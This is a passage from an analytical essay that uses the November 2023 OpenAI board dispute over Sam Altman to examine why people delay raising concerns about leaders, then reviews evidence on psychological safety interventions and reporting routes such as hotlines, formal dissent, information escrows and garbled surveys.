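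Sutskever's memo about Altman ran to 52 pages, while the New Yorker describes some seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary, a total that may include the memo about Brockman.

Sutskever's memo was less solid than its length suggested. OpenAI's lawyer asked him about the origin of each part, and the answer was usually Murati:

| Sutskever's allegation | Where he got it | Whom he did not ask |
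|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported what a company lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought about a safety review | Murati's screenshots | Kwon |
| Altman had lost an earlier job, running the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour | Murati, who described a talk with Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive | Lightcap |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him critical feedback | Murati's screenshots | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |

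Sutskever said that it had not occurred to him to speak to these people and that he had fully believed Murati. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He had suggested other people for the directors to question, but did not know whether anyone had.

The items varied in quality. The New Yorker quotes a Slack message in which Kwon told Murati he was confused about where Altman had got that impression, so the directors had a document to rely on even though nobody had questioned Kwon. Murati later gave the same account under oath. OpenAI called the matter "not a big deal", and Sutskever admitted he did not know whether the model eventually went through the review. The Y Combinator story reached the directors third-hand. Altman denies that anyone fired him, and Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham has said publicly that he only asked Altman to choose between it and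 OpenAI.

The 52-page memo was also weaker because it relied mainly on one informant, Murati. If she had misunderstood or resented Altman, the error would have affected most of it. But the directors also had evidence from Toner, who had checked the safety approvals herself, and from Sutskever, who said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would run. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes Murati's central complaint, that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Toner and Sutskever had both reported something like that.

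Amodei's notes would have added another account, and a fairly independent one. Sutskever had opposed Amodei in an earlier fight over who should run research at OpenAI and still thought Amodei's demands had been unfair, so a shared grievance is unlikely to explain why they agreed about Altman.

Secrecy made checking harder, because anyone interviewed might tell Altman. The deposition names at least six people whom Sutskever or the directors could have questioned. If each had a 10% chance of telling Altman, there was a 47% chance that at least one would. Questioning only the two most useful would have cut this to 19%. Directors could reasonably have accepted that risk to check an accusation this serious, and Sutskever did not say that he had weighed it.

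### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever invited Altman to a video call with the board and read him a short statement dismissing him. On legal advice, the directors told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the plan moments beforehand. Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor who sat on Microsoft's board, told the New Yorker that he had looked for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found nothing.

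Pressure on the directors grew quickly. The investment firm Thrive had been about to lead a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares for millions of dollars. Thrive suspended the deal and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

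On the Saturday or Sunday, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever was on a call about it with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He opposed the merger and recalled the other directors being much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with OpenAI's mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. The nonprofit's board had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's survival, so her answer had a basis in OpenAI's founding documents, but it was unlikely to reassure people whose jobs and savings depended on the company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right,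 but he did not think this was such a case.

A majority of employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned, and he was back within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined it.

### Why staff who had heard no reasons backed Altman

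Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". The four directors had spent weeks on the evidence, and he had considered removing Altman for a year, but employees got a single sentence of explanation on a Friday afternoon. They knew Altman as the leader of a very successful company, and many had probably never heard anyone speak of the directors with particular respect or distrust.

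The directors' silence also counted against them. Suppose an employee starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the board has solid evidence. The employee expects a board with solid evidence to give convincing details only 60% of the time, because lawyers may prevent it, and a board without such evidence to give them 10% of the time. When the board gives no details, the employee's estimate falls from 50% to 31%. Each further day without an explanation lowers it again.

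Signing was also the safer choice. In the threshold examples, the first person to speak against a leader takes the greatest risk, but at OpenAI that week the risk fell on people who did not sign. Colleagues called and messaged some who hesitated, pleading with them to sign. Employees who held out could expect to lose a share sale, and perhaps their workplace, if Altman did not return. Each new signature made it more likely that the others would leave, which made staying less attractive.

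The letter is weak evidence of what employees thought about Altman's honesty. Murati, who had supplied the screenshots, signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had written the memo. He testified that he signed to save the company and was not worried about his own equity. Many other signers probably did trust Altman, and some may have thought the board had treated him unfairly whatever he had done.

The directors had some reason to say so little. They had just made Murati interim chief executive, and publishing her screenshots would have exposed her as their main source while she was trying to keep the company together. But Toner's check on the safety approvals did not depend on Murati, and neither did what the directors knew about the release in India. They could perhaps have described either one without naming an informant, though their lawyers might still have objected.

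### What a year of waiting changed

Waiting gave Sutskever a board that could dismiss Altman, but it also made a dismissal harder to sustain. When he began to think about removing Altman, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. By November 2023 it had one of the best-known products in the world and another $10 billion from Microsoft, and its staff were close to a large payout, so far more people stood to lose if Altman left.

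Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the chance of winning the vote rose from 11% to 34% over the year, while the chance of the dismissal lasting fell from 80% to 25% because investors and staff had more at stake. The chance of both would be about 9% at the start of the year (0.11 × 0.8) and about 9% at the end (0.34 × 0.25). Sutskever counted the directors' votes carefully, but he seems to have given little thought to the people outside the board who could reverse the result.

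He also thought the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced". For most of the year nobody investigated, since there was no majority to report to. Once a majority formed, the directors had reason to act before Altman found out or the board changed again, so they had only a few weeks for checking that could have been spread over the year.

Secrecy kept Altman from heading off the discussions, and his quick return suggests that Sutskever was reasonable to fear he would. But it also meant that Altman could not answer each allegation before the vote. Some might have turned out to have innocent explanations, and a false explanation might have given the directors stronger evidence than they had.

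### Altman's answer and the outside review

Altman disputes claims that he is dishonest. In court he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to California Insider, he also testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings. He told the New Yorker that he had been too much of a "conflict avoider", especially early in his career.

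A dislike of conflict could explain much of what is in the file. Someone who dislikes conflict may give two colleagues different answers because each wants to hear something different, without planning to deceive either. This would not explain everything, such as the statement about the safety panel. The directors would also still face much the same difficulty, because they could not rely on what the chief executive told them.

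The departing directors had insisted on an independent inquiry. Taylor and Summers oversaw it, and the law firm WilmerHale carried it out. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman would stay and rejoin the board. It published about 800 words on the inquiry, in which it acknowledged a "breakdown in trust".

The lawyers briefed Taylor and Summers orally instead of writing a report, and Taylor later said there had been "no need for a formal written report". Six people close to the inquiry told the New Yorker that it seemed designed to limit transparency, and some employees hesitated to speak because they doubted that they would stay anonymous. Some of the lawyers defended the inquiry as independent and comprehensive, and Taylor called it thorough. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers but felt too removed from the inquiry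 to judge it.

According to the New Yorker, the investigators spent much of their effort looking for clear criminality. If so, much of their work did not address the directors' concern, which was a pattern of behaviour rather than a crime. An investigation could find no crime and still leave open whether a board could believe its chief executive. Without a written report, later directors and staff cannot see which episodes the investigators examined or how they explained them.

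The trial in May 2026 made many of these episodes public, but through lawyers arguing for their clients. Musk wanted Altman removed and runs a competing AI company, so his side had a strong incentive to present the worst episodes, while OpenAI's lawyers had one to point out gaps in the evidence. The verdict rested on Musk having filed his claims too late and did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors.

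## What leaders and teams can do to make speaking up safer

Psychological safety is supposed to make secrecy like Sutskever's unnecessary. A few researchers have run trials, mostly in ordinary companies, to test whether leaders can create it. They mostly measured how safe people felt, which is easier to measure than how often people spoke up.

### A one-page guide for managers

The largest of these trials took place at Sandoz, a generic drug maker then owned by the Swiss company Novartis. In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) randomly divided 684 teams of office workers into three groups. After some teams dropped out, they analysed the remaining 544, which had 4,349 employees. Fernandez Castro, the paper's first author, gives a fuller account in a later thesis.

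In September 2021, Sandoz's leadership emailed the managers in two of the groups, asking them to hold regular one-to-one meetings with each team member and to use the meetings to build psychological safety. One group also got a one-page guide on finding out what mattered to each person in the long run, and the other got a guide on removing whatever kept people from doing their best work. Three reminders followed over six weeks. Managers in the control group were told only that a study of meeting habits was under way.

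Before and after, employees rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that they felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues and that their team valued different perspectives. A separate survey asked whether they felt free to speak their mind at the company without fear of negative consequences.

| | Average score | Effect of "personal needs" guide | Effect of "obstacles" guide |
|---|---|---|---|
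| Safety within the team | 82.9 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| Free to speak one's mind in the company | 75.6 | +0.1 | −1.2 |
| Team safety, least safe third of teams | 69.3 | +4.9 | +1.0 |
| Team safety, middle third | 84.9 | +0.6 | +2.9 |
| Team safety, junior managers | 79.2 | +3.1 | +1.4 |
| Team safety, senior managers | 85.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Of these effects, only the 1.7, 4.9, 2.9 and 3.1 are statistically significant. The main gain of 1.7 points (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 3.2) is 14% of a standard deviation. That is small, but the company only had to send a handful of emails, which managers were free to ignore. In the 144 teams with calendar data, managers with the "personal needs" guide went from about 1.4 to about 1.8 meetings a month with each person.

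The answers about speaking one's mind in the company matter more for leadership concerns, and they did not change. The interval for those answers runs from about −1.7 to +1.9, so a large improvement is unlikely. Feeling safe with their own manager evidently did not make people feel safer with the organization above that manager.

Nobody knows how long the gain lasted. The second survey came within weeks of the last reminder, and in January 2022 Sandoz began extending the method to the whole company, which left no untreated group for later comparison. The results for junior managers and for the teams that felt least safe come from exploratory analyses of smaller groups, so they are tentative. If they hold, an AI company that has quickly promoted many researchers to manager might gain more than Sandoz did, while a safety team that already trusts its manager would gain almost nothing.

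### Telling the team what others have criticized

Leaders may make their teams feel safer by telling them about criticism they have received themselves. Coutifaris and Grant (2022), in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, randomly assigned leaders in several companies either to do this or to follow the more common advice of asking their teams for criticism. A year later, teams felt safer if their leaders had shared criticism, but not if their leaders had asked for it.

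Grant describes the trial in strategy+business' *Building a culture of learning at work*. Asking for criticism worked for about a week. Then some managers became defensive about what they heard, and others found the comments useless or felt unable to act on them. They stopped asking, and their teams stopped answering. The managers who shared criticism told their teams about a time when it had helped them and what they were now trying to improve. This had less effect in the first week, but the managers had committed themselves in public and shown employees which comments would be useful. Some later held open question sessions or began every one-to-one meeting by asking for criticism.

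The explanation is less secure than the result itself because it comes from interviews with leaders and employees two years after the trial, and people who know that a method worked can usually find a reason why. Executives who fear looking weak may care more about another finding, summarized in Beasley's *Should you be forthcoming about your shortcomings?*, that sharing did not lower employees' opinion of their leader's competence.

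Grant later tried an organization-wide version at the Gates Foundation. Melinda Gates read harsh comments from staff surveys aloud on camera and responded to them. One randomly chosen group of employees watched this video, another watched her describe the culture she wanted in general terms, and a third watched nothing. Afterwards, the first group was the most inclined to recognize their own shortcomings and work on them. Grant also writes that people became more willing to take problems to senior leaders, but that seems to be a later impression, not a result of the experiment.

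### Training people to speak

Besides relying on leaders, airlines and hospitals train junior staff to challenge senior colleagues, and some companies teach similar skills. One reason to do this is that many people keep quiet out of habit even when nobody would punish them. But a course can make people more confident without making them speak up more, and the Amsterdam experiment showed that confidence is a poor predictor of action.

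Kobayashi (2025), in *Effectiveness of a Group-Based Psychological Safety Intervention to Prevent Workplace Bullying*, ran a trial at a Japanese pharmaceutical plant. She randomly assigned whole departments because coworkers would have passed the lessons on to each other. Psychologists gave 156 employees a single three-hour session on handling stress and stating their views clearly, with a review video a month later. Over the next six months, these employees reported feeling safer with their supervisors and teams. Later they reported being more inclined to consult others about problems, and less bullying.

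These results are all self-reported, and people who have just spent three hours learning to be open may feel they should report more openness. The plant had only 14 departments, so a change of mood in one or two could look like an effect of the course. All the managers had also been trained in anger management and empathetic leadership, and the same session might achieve less under managers who had not. Participants practised making a difficult request and asking a colleague to change their expectations, which is very different from telling a director that the chief executive has misled the board.

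A better test would count what people submit. Klein (2025), in *Encouraging employees to submit ideas*, registered a trial of this kind at a medium-sized German company. All employees get a letter inviting them to submit ideas through an online form, and some letters include a message meant to make employees feel safe. The same design would work for concerns, but a rise in the number submitted would not show whether people were raising the serious ones.

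### What surveys of teams add

The trials grew out of older research that compared teams without trying to change them. Amy Edmondson's 1999 study of work teams, which made psychological safety a standard subject of research, linked it to leaders who coach their teams. *Beyond Separate Emergence*, a review of research on team learning, describes her argument that good leadership improves a team's performance through learning, but only if members feel able to question assumptions. In 2006, Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson found that health care teams felt safer under inclusive leaders, who invite others' views and show that they value them. A year later, Detert and Burris reported that employees spoke up more to managers they saw as open.

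Some people need a clearer invitation to speak up than others. *I like what you are saying, but only if i feel safe*, a study of health care teams, cites research in which nurses needed more assurance than physicians that their views were welcome. Similarly, a junior engineer may need a vice-president to address her by name and say that her doubts are wanted, while a senior scientist would share his without being asked.

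Surveys can make a leader's influence look much larger than it is. At Sandoz, before the trial began, teams' ratings of their manager's quality correlated almost perfectly with their psychological safety (0.90), but when the trial changed how managers behaved, safety rose by 14% of a standard deviation. Many people who like their boss probably give favorable answers to every question, which would inflate the correlation, and a safe team may also make its manager look good.

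The link can be much weaker when researchers look at specific behaviour. *Leader behaviors to improve teamwork during interprofessional rounds in the NICU* found that, in neonatal intensive care, what leaders did to encourage teamwork explained about 4% of the differences in how safe staff felt and about the same share of the differences in how much they said they spoke up. The link runs in the same direction as in the older studies, but its size is closer to that in the Sandoz trial.

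### Why an invitation needs an answer

The worked example from earlier helps to explain why asking for criticism wears off. The engineer there needed a certainty of C ÷ (q × B) before speaking, with the benefit B set at 100. A sincere invitation lowers C, the personal cost. Visible action on someone's earlier concern raises q, the chance of change. Suppose the only person within reach is the executive who is loyal to the chief executive:

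| | q | C | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.05 | 15 | 3 |
| The executive invites criticism | 0.05 | 5 | 1 |
| The executive visibly acts on earlier concerns | 0.15 | 15 | 1 |
| Both | 0.15 | 5 | 0.33 |

With only one of these changes, the engineer would still stay silent unless completely certain, but with both, it becomes worth raising a concern that has only a one-in-three chance of being right.

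When leaders invite concerns, people also learn whether leaders act on them. Suppose an engineer thinks a new executive is equally likely to act on half of all concerns or on one in twenty, and that the personal harm from speaking up is 8% as large as the benefit of having a valid concern acted on. At first, the engineer will speak up when at least 29% sure the concern is valid. After one ignored concern, the engineer will need to be 39% sure, and after three, 75%. After five, the engineer will stay silent even when certain. Without the invitation, the engineer would have raised fewer small concerns and might still have some hope that a serious one would be acted on.

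The claim that an empty invitation to speak up does harm is plausible and partly supported, but unproven. Rosen reports that people speak up more after a manager endorses their ideas and less after a rejection, and that rejection does the most harm to those who plan to stay. However, the trial by Coutifaris and Grant found only that asking for criticism brought no lasting gain. It did not show that teams ended up feeling less safe than if nobody had asked.

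Leaders can keep people speaking up without agreeing with every concern. According to Rosen, employees are more willing to try again if the manager explains a refusal considerately, and the film studio Pixar requires people who reject an idea to offer suggestions in return. Similarly, a director who looks into a doubt about the chief executive and finds an innocent explanation could describe the checks to the person who raised the doubt. Much of the rest may have to stay confidential, but if the director said nothing, that person couldn't tell whether anyone had looked into it.

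An award for speaking up might bring in more suggestions, but it can do little for people who have to stay anonymous, because rewards work through reputation. In another trial in her thesis, Fernandez Castro studied 908 employees of a financial company in Uganda. In some branches, staff voted for their most supportive colleagues, who received a public award. When the company later asked for volunteers to share their expertise, 56% of employees in those branches came forward if managers would see their names, compared with 43% in other branches. When nobody would see the names, 44% came forward in the award branches and 43% in the others.

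### When the doubt is about the leader

All of these methods depend on a leader who wants to hear criticism, and they let the leader choose which criticism to share. Some employees in Grant's trial suspected that their managers were picking comments that made the managers look good. A chief executive may admit to being impatient or bad at delegating but is unlikely to repeat an accusation of lying to the directors. Altman's admission that he had been too much of a "conflict avoider" was of the milder kind. Staff who hear such admissions learn that they can safely criticize the leader's manner, and they may wrongly conclude that they can also safely question the leader's honesty.

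Coutifaris and Grant also studied chief executives. Board members rated top management teams as psychologically safer when the chief executive shared criticism or sought it. None of the other studies comes as close to the top of a company, but board members see the management team mostly when the chief executive presents it to them. If a chief executive talked frankly to the board about small failings, the board could rate the team as safe even though the executives in it were afraid to speak. None of the trials asked anyone whether they doubted their leader's honesty.

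If a leader is dishonest, accepting an invitation to speak up can be dangerous, because it shows the leader who has doubts. Lochridge lost his job at OceanGate that way. Employees in that position need to reach someone the leader does not control, which is why companies set up anonymous hotlines and other channels that bypass the leader.

Lower-level managers can still shorten an earlier part of the delay. The Sandoz guides made people feel safer sharing feedback with colleagues, which should also make it easier for them to compare their concerns about a leader. A team leader at an AI company could also ask people in one-to-one meetings whether they want anything passed upwards, and whether to include their name. The team leader would then have to report back on what happened, or people would soon stop answering.

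Directors can use these methods too, without the chief executive's help. They could tell staff what criticism the board has received and what they changed because of it. They could also follow Grant's advice in strategy+business and judge decisions by how people made them as well as by how they turned out. If a board routinely read the records behind a few release decisions each year, including ones that went well, asking for them would not signal distrust. The board would also not have to rely on one director thinking to ask, as OpenAI's board relied on Toner.

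## Reporting routes that bypass the leader

A reporting route is any set path for raising a concern. Whether it works depends on its rules about who opens the report, who learns the reporter's name, and what the recipient must do next and by when.

### Hotlines

Most large American companies have a hotline because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron collapsed, requires listed companies to let employees raise accounting concerns anonymously. Employees report by phone or web form, usually to an outside vendor. The vendor issues a case number so that an investigator can question the reporter without learning their name. It then sends the report to people the company has chosen, typically in compliance, legal or human resources.

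Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. NAVEX supplied the data without names or free text. Human resources matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports, business integrity 15.7%, misuse of company assets 11.8% and workplace safety 8.1%. Accounting, the subject Congress had in mind, made up 0.7%.

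Companies that received more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers' summary of an earlier draft of their paper, links a one-standard-deviation rise in hotline use to 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 6.9% fewer over three years. Settlements were 8.9% smaller the next year and 20.4% smaller over three years.

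Lawsuits did not increase along with reports, so the rise in reports was not mainly a sign of more problems, as a director might assume. But the data cannot show that hotlines prevented lawsuits, since a company whose staff trust its managers may both hear more complaints and give people less cause to sue. In the draft, companies whose managers were better shielded from shareholders used their hotlines less, as did companies whose accounts showed more signs of manipulation. One would most expect doubts about the leader at these companies.

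The weak point in reporting a concern about a leader is who receives the report. The general counsel who opens it probably works for the person it names. A board can have its hotline vendor send any report that names the chief executive or the general counsel only to one independent director. It can then test this by filing a made-up report and checking who receives it. Anonymity also fails to protect the reporter if only a few people could have known the details.

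People who learn of a problem from others have less to fear from reporting it, and they may be good sources. National Law Review's *A high number of internal whistleblowers "reflects a positive feedback culture"* describes hotline research in which first-hand reports usually concerned minor, self-serving matters, while second-hand reports uncovered major company-wide problems. Investigators still need to trace second-hand reports to their origin.

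### Dissent on the record

Before the loss of Columbia, engineers gave up on a request they thought managers had refused. After the accident, NASA gave its staff a formal way to dissent. Someone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can insist that it go to the next level of management. Both sides write down the facts they agree on and the points they dispute, and the higher manager decides and records the reasons. The dissenter can keep appealing, in principle up to the head of the agency. NASA also has engineering, safety and medical authorities whose funding and reporting lines are separate from those of the programmes they check.

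Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can submit a disagreement in writing as what the agency calls a differing professional opinion. A small panel, with one member drawn from names the employee suggests, examines it. A senior manager then gives a written decision, which the employee can appeal. Staff can also decline to sign off on a document and have their reasons attached to it.

These procedures do little for people who are afraid to speak up, because everyone involved learns the dissenter's name. They help people whose concerns go unanswered, because a manager must respond to a formal dissent. Both agencies have used their procedures for many years, but without a comparison group, we cannot tell how many dissents would otherwise have been ignored.

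A dissent also has to concern a decision, not a chief executive's character, and at both agencies it can go no higher than the people in charge. An AI company could add a step by sending a researcher's written objection to a model release to the independent directors before the release. A researcher who doubted the chief executive's judgement could then raise that doubt as an objection to a specific decision, which is much easier to examine.

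### Intermediaries who keep the name

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning had not spread beyond that airline. The Federal Aviation Administration responded by inviting pilots to report their errors and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports.

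NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff may call a reporter with questions, then return the part of the report that identifies the person and publish the rest. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone, and it normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots, controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports. Sending the reports to NASA made the scheme acceptable, because NASA had no power over pilots and no interest in punishing them.

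A reporting system that removes names fits leadership concerns badly, because it also removes the name of the accused. An independent body could, for example, use such a system to collect accounts of shortened safety reviews from several AI companies and publish the pattern. Directors would then learn what to ask about, but not whether their own chief executive was honest.

England's health service uses intermediaries who work inside the organization. In 2015 Robert Francis, a barrister who had led the inquiry into neglect at Stafford Hospital, recommended that every hospital trust appoint someone for staff to take concerns to. These Freedom to Speak Up Guardians listen, pass the concern to someone who can act, keep the person's name private unless they agree to share it, and check that they get an answer. Guardians can go to the chief executive and the board. Staff brought them more than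 30,000 cases in 2023–24.

Guardians can reduce delay by telling an unsure nurse whether a worry is worth raising and then passing it upwards. But the trust pays them, and they have no power to investigate or to compel a reply. The number of cases doesn't show how many people would otherwise have kept quiet. In July 2025, following Penny Dash's review of patient safety bodies, the government decided to close the National Guardian's Office, which had trained and supported the guardians. Trusts were to keep their local guardians. The closure could matter most when a complaint is about a guardian's own chief executive and the guardian needs outside advice.

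### Escrows that wait for a second report

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed a remedy for the fear of being the first to complain. A person deposits a complaint with a trusted intermediary, who keeps it sealed until a set number of other people have complained about the same individual, then sends all the complaints to the authorities together. Depositors never know whether their complaint is the first or the one that triggers their release. Because the complaints stay sealed, a false accuser cannot copy an earlier story, and if two accounts describe the same unusual behaviour, each makes the other more believable.

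From 2015, Callisto, an American nonprofit, let students who had been sexually assaulted save a dated account and have it sent to their university only if someone else named the same person. Callisto later stopped sending matches to universities and instead had a lawyer contact each student to explain their options.

Some deposits never find a match and stay sealed for ever, so Ayres and Unkovic wanted depositors to remain free to complain openly at any time. They also warned that an escrow can be heavily used without being useful, since some depositors might otherwise have gone straight to the authorities. They thought escrows were most likely to help where people report too little and more than one person is likely to know of the wrongdoing.

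In the earlier example from Lee and Suen's model, two true victims, each waiting for the other, both held back 30% of the time. An escrow that both trusted would remove that risk, but a match in escrow can be weaker evidence than two open accusations. If depositing is so safe that false accusers do it as readily as true ones, the only remaining difference is that true victims are three times as likely to be joined by a second accuser (0.6 against 0.2). A matched pair then raises a director's suspicion from 20% to 43%, whereas two prompt, open accusations raised it to 66% because going first took more confidence. The match would fall short of the 50% at which that director acts, unless the details of the two accounts also agreed.

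The matching rule needs a further change if it is to cover a chief executive. When two students name the same professor, the coincidence is striking. But at a company of 3,000, if only 1% of staff hold a grudge against the chief executive, 30 people could match with each other by name alone. The escrow would have to match accounts of similar conduct, such as two reports that directors received false information, and someone would have to read the accounts to do that. Most existing escrows give the intermediary as little discretion as possible.

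Such a reader would be more useful combining suspicions than matching accusations. Ayres and Unkovic also describe suspicion escrows, which accept mere suspicions. In the earlier example of nine odd incidents, none of the three colleagues would have accused anyone, but all three might have deposited a note, and the reader would have had grounds for 67% suspicion. With sealed notes, Sutskever and Toner might also have learned months earlier that they both doubted Altman.

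### Garbled survey answers

Besides delaying reports, as an escrow does, an organization can protect people by mixing false reports in with the true ones. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested this method in two Bangladeshi garment factories (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023).

The method, called hard garbling, applies to a yes-or-no question where "yes" is the dangerous answer. The computer records every "yes" as "yes", but it also records a fixed share of the "no" answers as "yes". Suppose 100 people answer honestly and 10 of them have suffered harassment. If the computer changes one in five of the other 90 answers, it records 10 + 18 = 28 complaints. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the true rate:

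true rate = (recorded rate − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = (0.28 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.10

A manager who steals the file and finds a particular worker's "yes" learns much less. Only 10 of the 28 recorded complaints are genuine, so the chance that the worker complained is 36%, and she can plausibly deny it. The protection is strongest when few people have something to report:

| People out of 100 who answer "yes" | Complaints recorded | Chance that a recorded "yes" is genuine |
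|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 5% |
| 10 | 28 | 36% |
| 30 | 44 | 68% |
| 50 | 60 | 83% |

The method makes estimates less accurate. If the computer tosses a weighted coin for each of the 90 "no" answers, the estimate of 10% has a standard error of nearly five percentage points. Boudreau and colleagues reduced the noise by fixing the number of altered records in advance, at two in every ten. In a group of 100, this cuts the standard error to about 1.5 points.

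Researchers have used a similar method since 1965, but it relied on respondents to randomize their own answers. A worker might roll a die in private, say "yes" on a one or two, and answer truthfully otherwise. Frightened people often ignore the die and say "no", and if everyone does so, a "yes" can no longer be attributed to the die. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, by Chassang and Zehnder, shows in theory that such methods do no better than asking directly, whereas having the system itself distort answers does bring out more information.

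The Bangladeshi company, which employed more than 25,000 people, wanted to know how supervisors treated its workers. Interviewers reached 2,245 of them by phone outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to a plain or a garbled version of the survey. Workers who got the garbled version heard the rule explained and answered two questions to check that they had understood it. Interviewers also spent time building rapport with some workers, and did not ask some others to name their team or supervisor.

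| In the past year | Said "yes" to the plain question | Rise caused by garbling | Estimated rate from all garbled versions | Rate the company's own channels would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | +4.5 points | 13.5% | 3.7% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | +4.4 points | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | +4.8 points | 7.7% | 1.9% |

All three rises were statistically significant. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290% and reports of sexual harassment by 271%. Based on workers' accounts of what they had already reported, the company's own channels would have revealed between a sixth and a quarter of what the garbled survey did. Neither building rapport nor leaving out the names had a clear effect on its own.

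Confusion doesn't seem to explain the result. About 9% of the workers in the garbled group got a comprehension question wrong, but when the researchers counted all of them as having answered "no", rises of between 3.6 and 3.8 points remained. Workers may instead have responded to the soothing words in the script, which told them the system was "set up so that it’s safe to report". The two groups gave similar answers to another sensitive question that interviewers asked everyone directly, which is evidence against this explanation, but Boudreau and colleagues say they cannot settle the point. They suggest a trial that uses the same words but alters only one answer in 100.

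They also found that, of the teams where someone reported sexual harassment, only 8% had another such report. The figure for threats was 17%. They conclude that requiring two accusers, as an escrow does, would miss most cases. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the calculation used about seven workers from each team, while the teams averaged 53. If 7.7% of a whole team had suffered sexual harassment, that would be about four people, or two for each supervisor on a typical line. Many of the victims who seemed isolated may have had teammates with the same experience whom the calculation left out.

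An AI company could use the method to ask all its staff whether, in the past year, the chief executive had told them something about safety that they later found to be untrue. Staff would not need to name their teams, because the question is about only one person. An outside firm would give the corrected percentage to the independent directors. Publishing it would also show staff how many colleagues shared their doubts. But a percentage contains no dates or documents, so it can do little more than start an inquiry. The method also fails for the small group that knows most. If eight executives answer and none has any doubts, there is still about a 20% chance that the computer will record three or more complaints.

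The trial was about supervisors, and the company's managers received only totals, so no supervisor could lose their job over the answers. It is unknown whether people would still answer honestly if a leader's position depended on the result.

### Routes that begin with the directors

All of the routes above depend on employees choosing to use them. Directors can also look for concerns themselves. Most ways of doing this cost little, but most are supported by arguments rather than trials.

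The simplest route is for directors to meet without the chief executive. American stock exchanges require the outside directors of listed companies to do this regularly, but private companies don't have to. The Israeli boards described earlier almost never did. Regularly scheduled meetings, held whether or not anyone has something to say, avoid the alarm that a special meeting would cause. But directors can share only what they already know.

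Scheduled private talks with senior staff can add to what directors know. The schedule also protects people by hiding who raised a concern, as garbling does, but without a computer. If an independent director talks to each of the ten most senior people twice a year and later asks the chief executive an awkward question, any of the ten could have prompted it, whereas if only the head of safety has ever asked for a meeting, the chief executive knows whom to blame. For this to work, the director has to ask everyone the same specific questions, such as whether the chief executive has described their views to others incorrectly. An executive close to the chief executive may still say nothing, or report the questions back.

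The board's own lawyers can check an accusation without going through the company's legal department. Hiring them at the first rumour would look hostile, so it is better to have them on retainer already. Staff need to know that these lawyers act for the board and not for the employee who talks to them. Legal privilege can also keep the findings secret, and directors who want a lasting record must ask for a written report, which OpenAI's directors did not get after Altman's return.

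Internal audit is a permanent version of the same idea. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes a team that is independent of senior management, checks how well a company manages its risks, and reports directly to the board. It could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but notes that auditors can fall under management's influence. If the chief executive decides the head auditor's pay, reporting to the board gives the team little real independence. Tips exposed far more of the frauds described earlier than internal audit did, so the contact point may matter as much as the audits.

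*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that an ethics board could also receive whistleblowers' reports and pass them to the directors. The paper calls this role promising but delicate, because staff must trust the board and someone on it must have experience of such cases. Axon, which makes Taser weapons, gives some reason for caution. Nine of the eleven members of its ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for armed drones in schools without consulting them.

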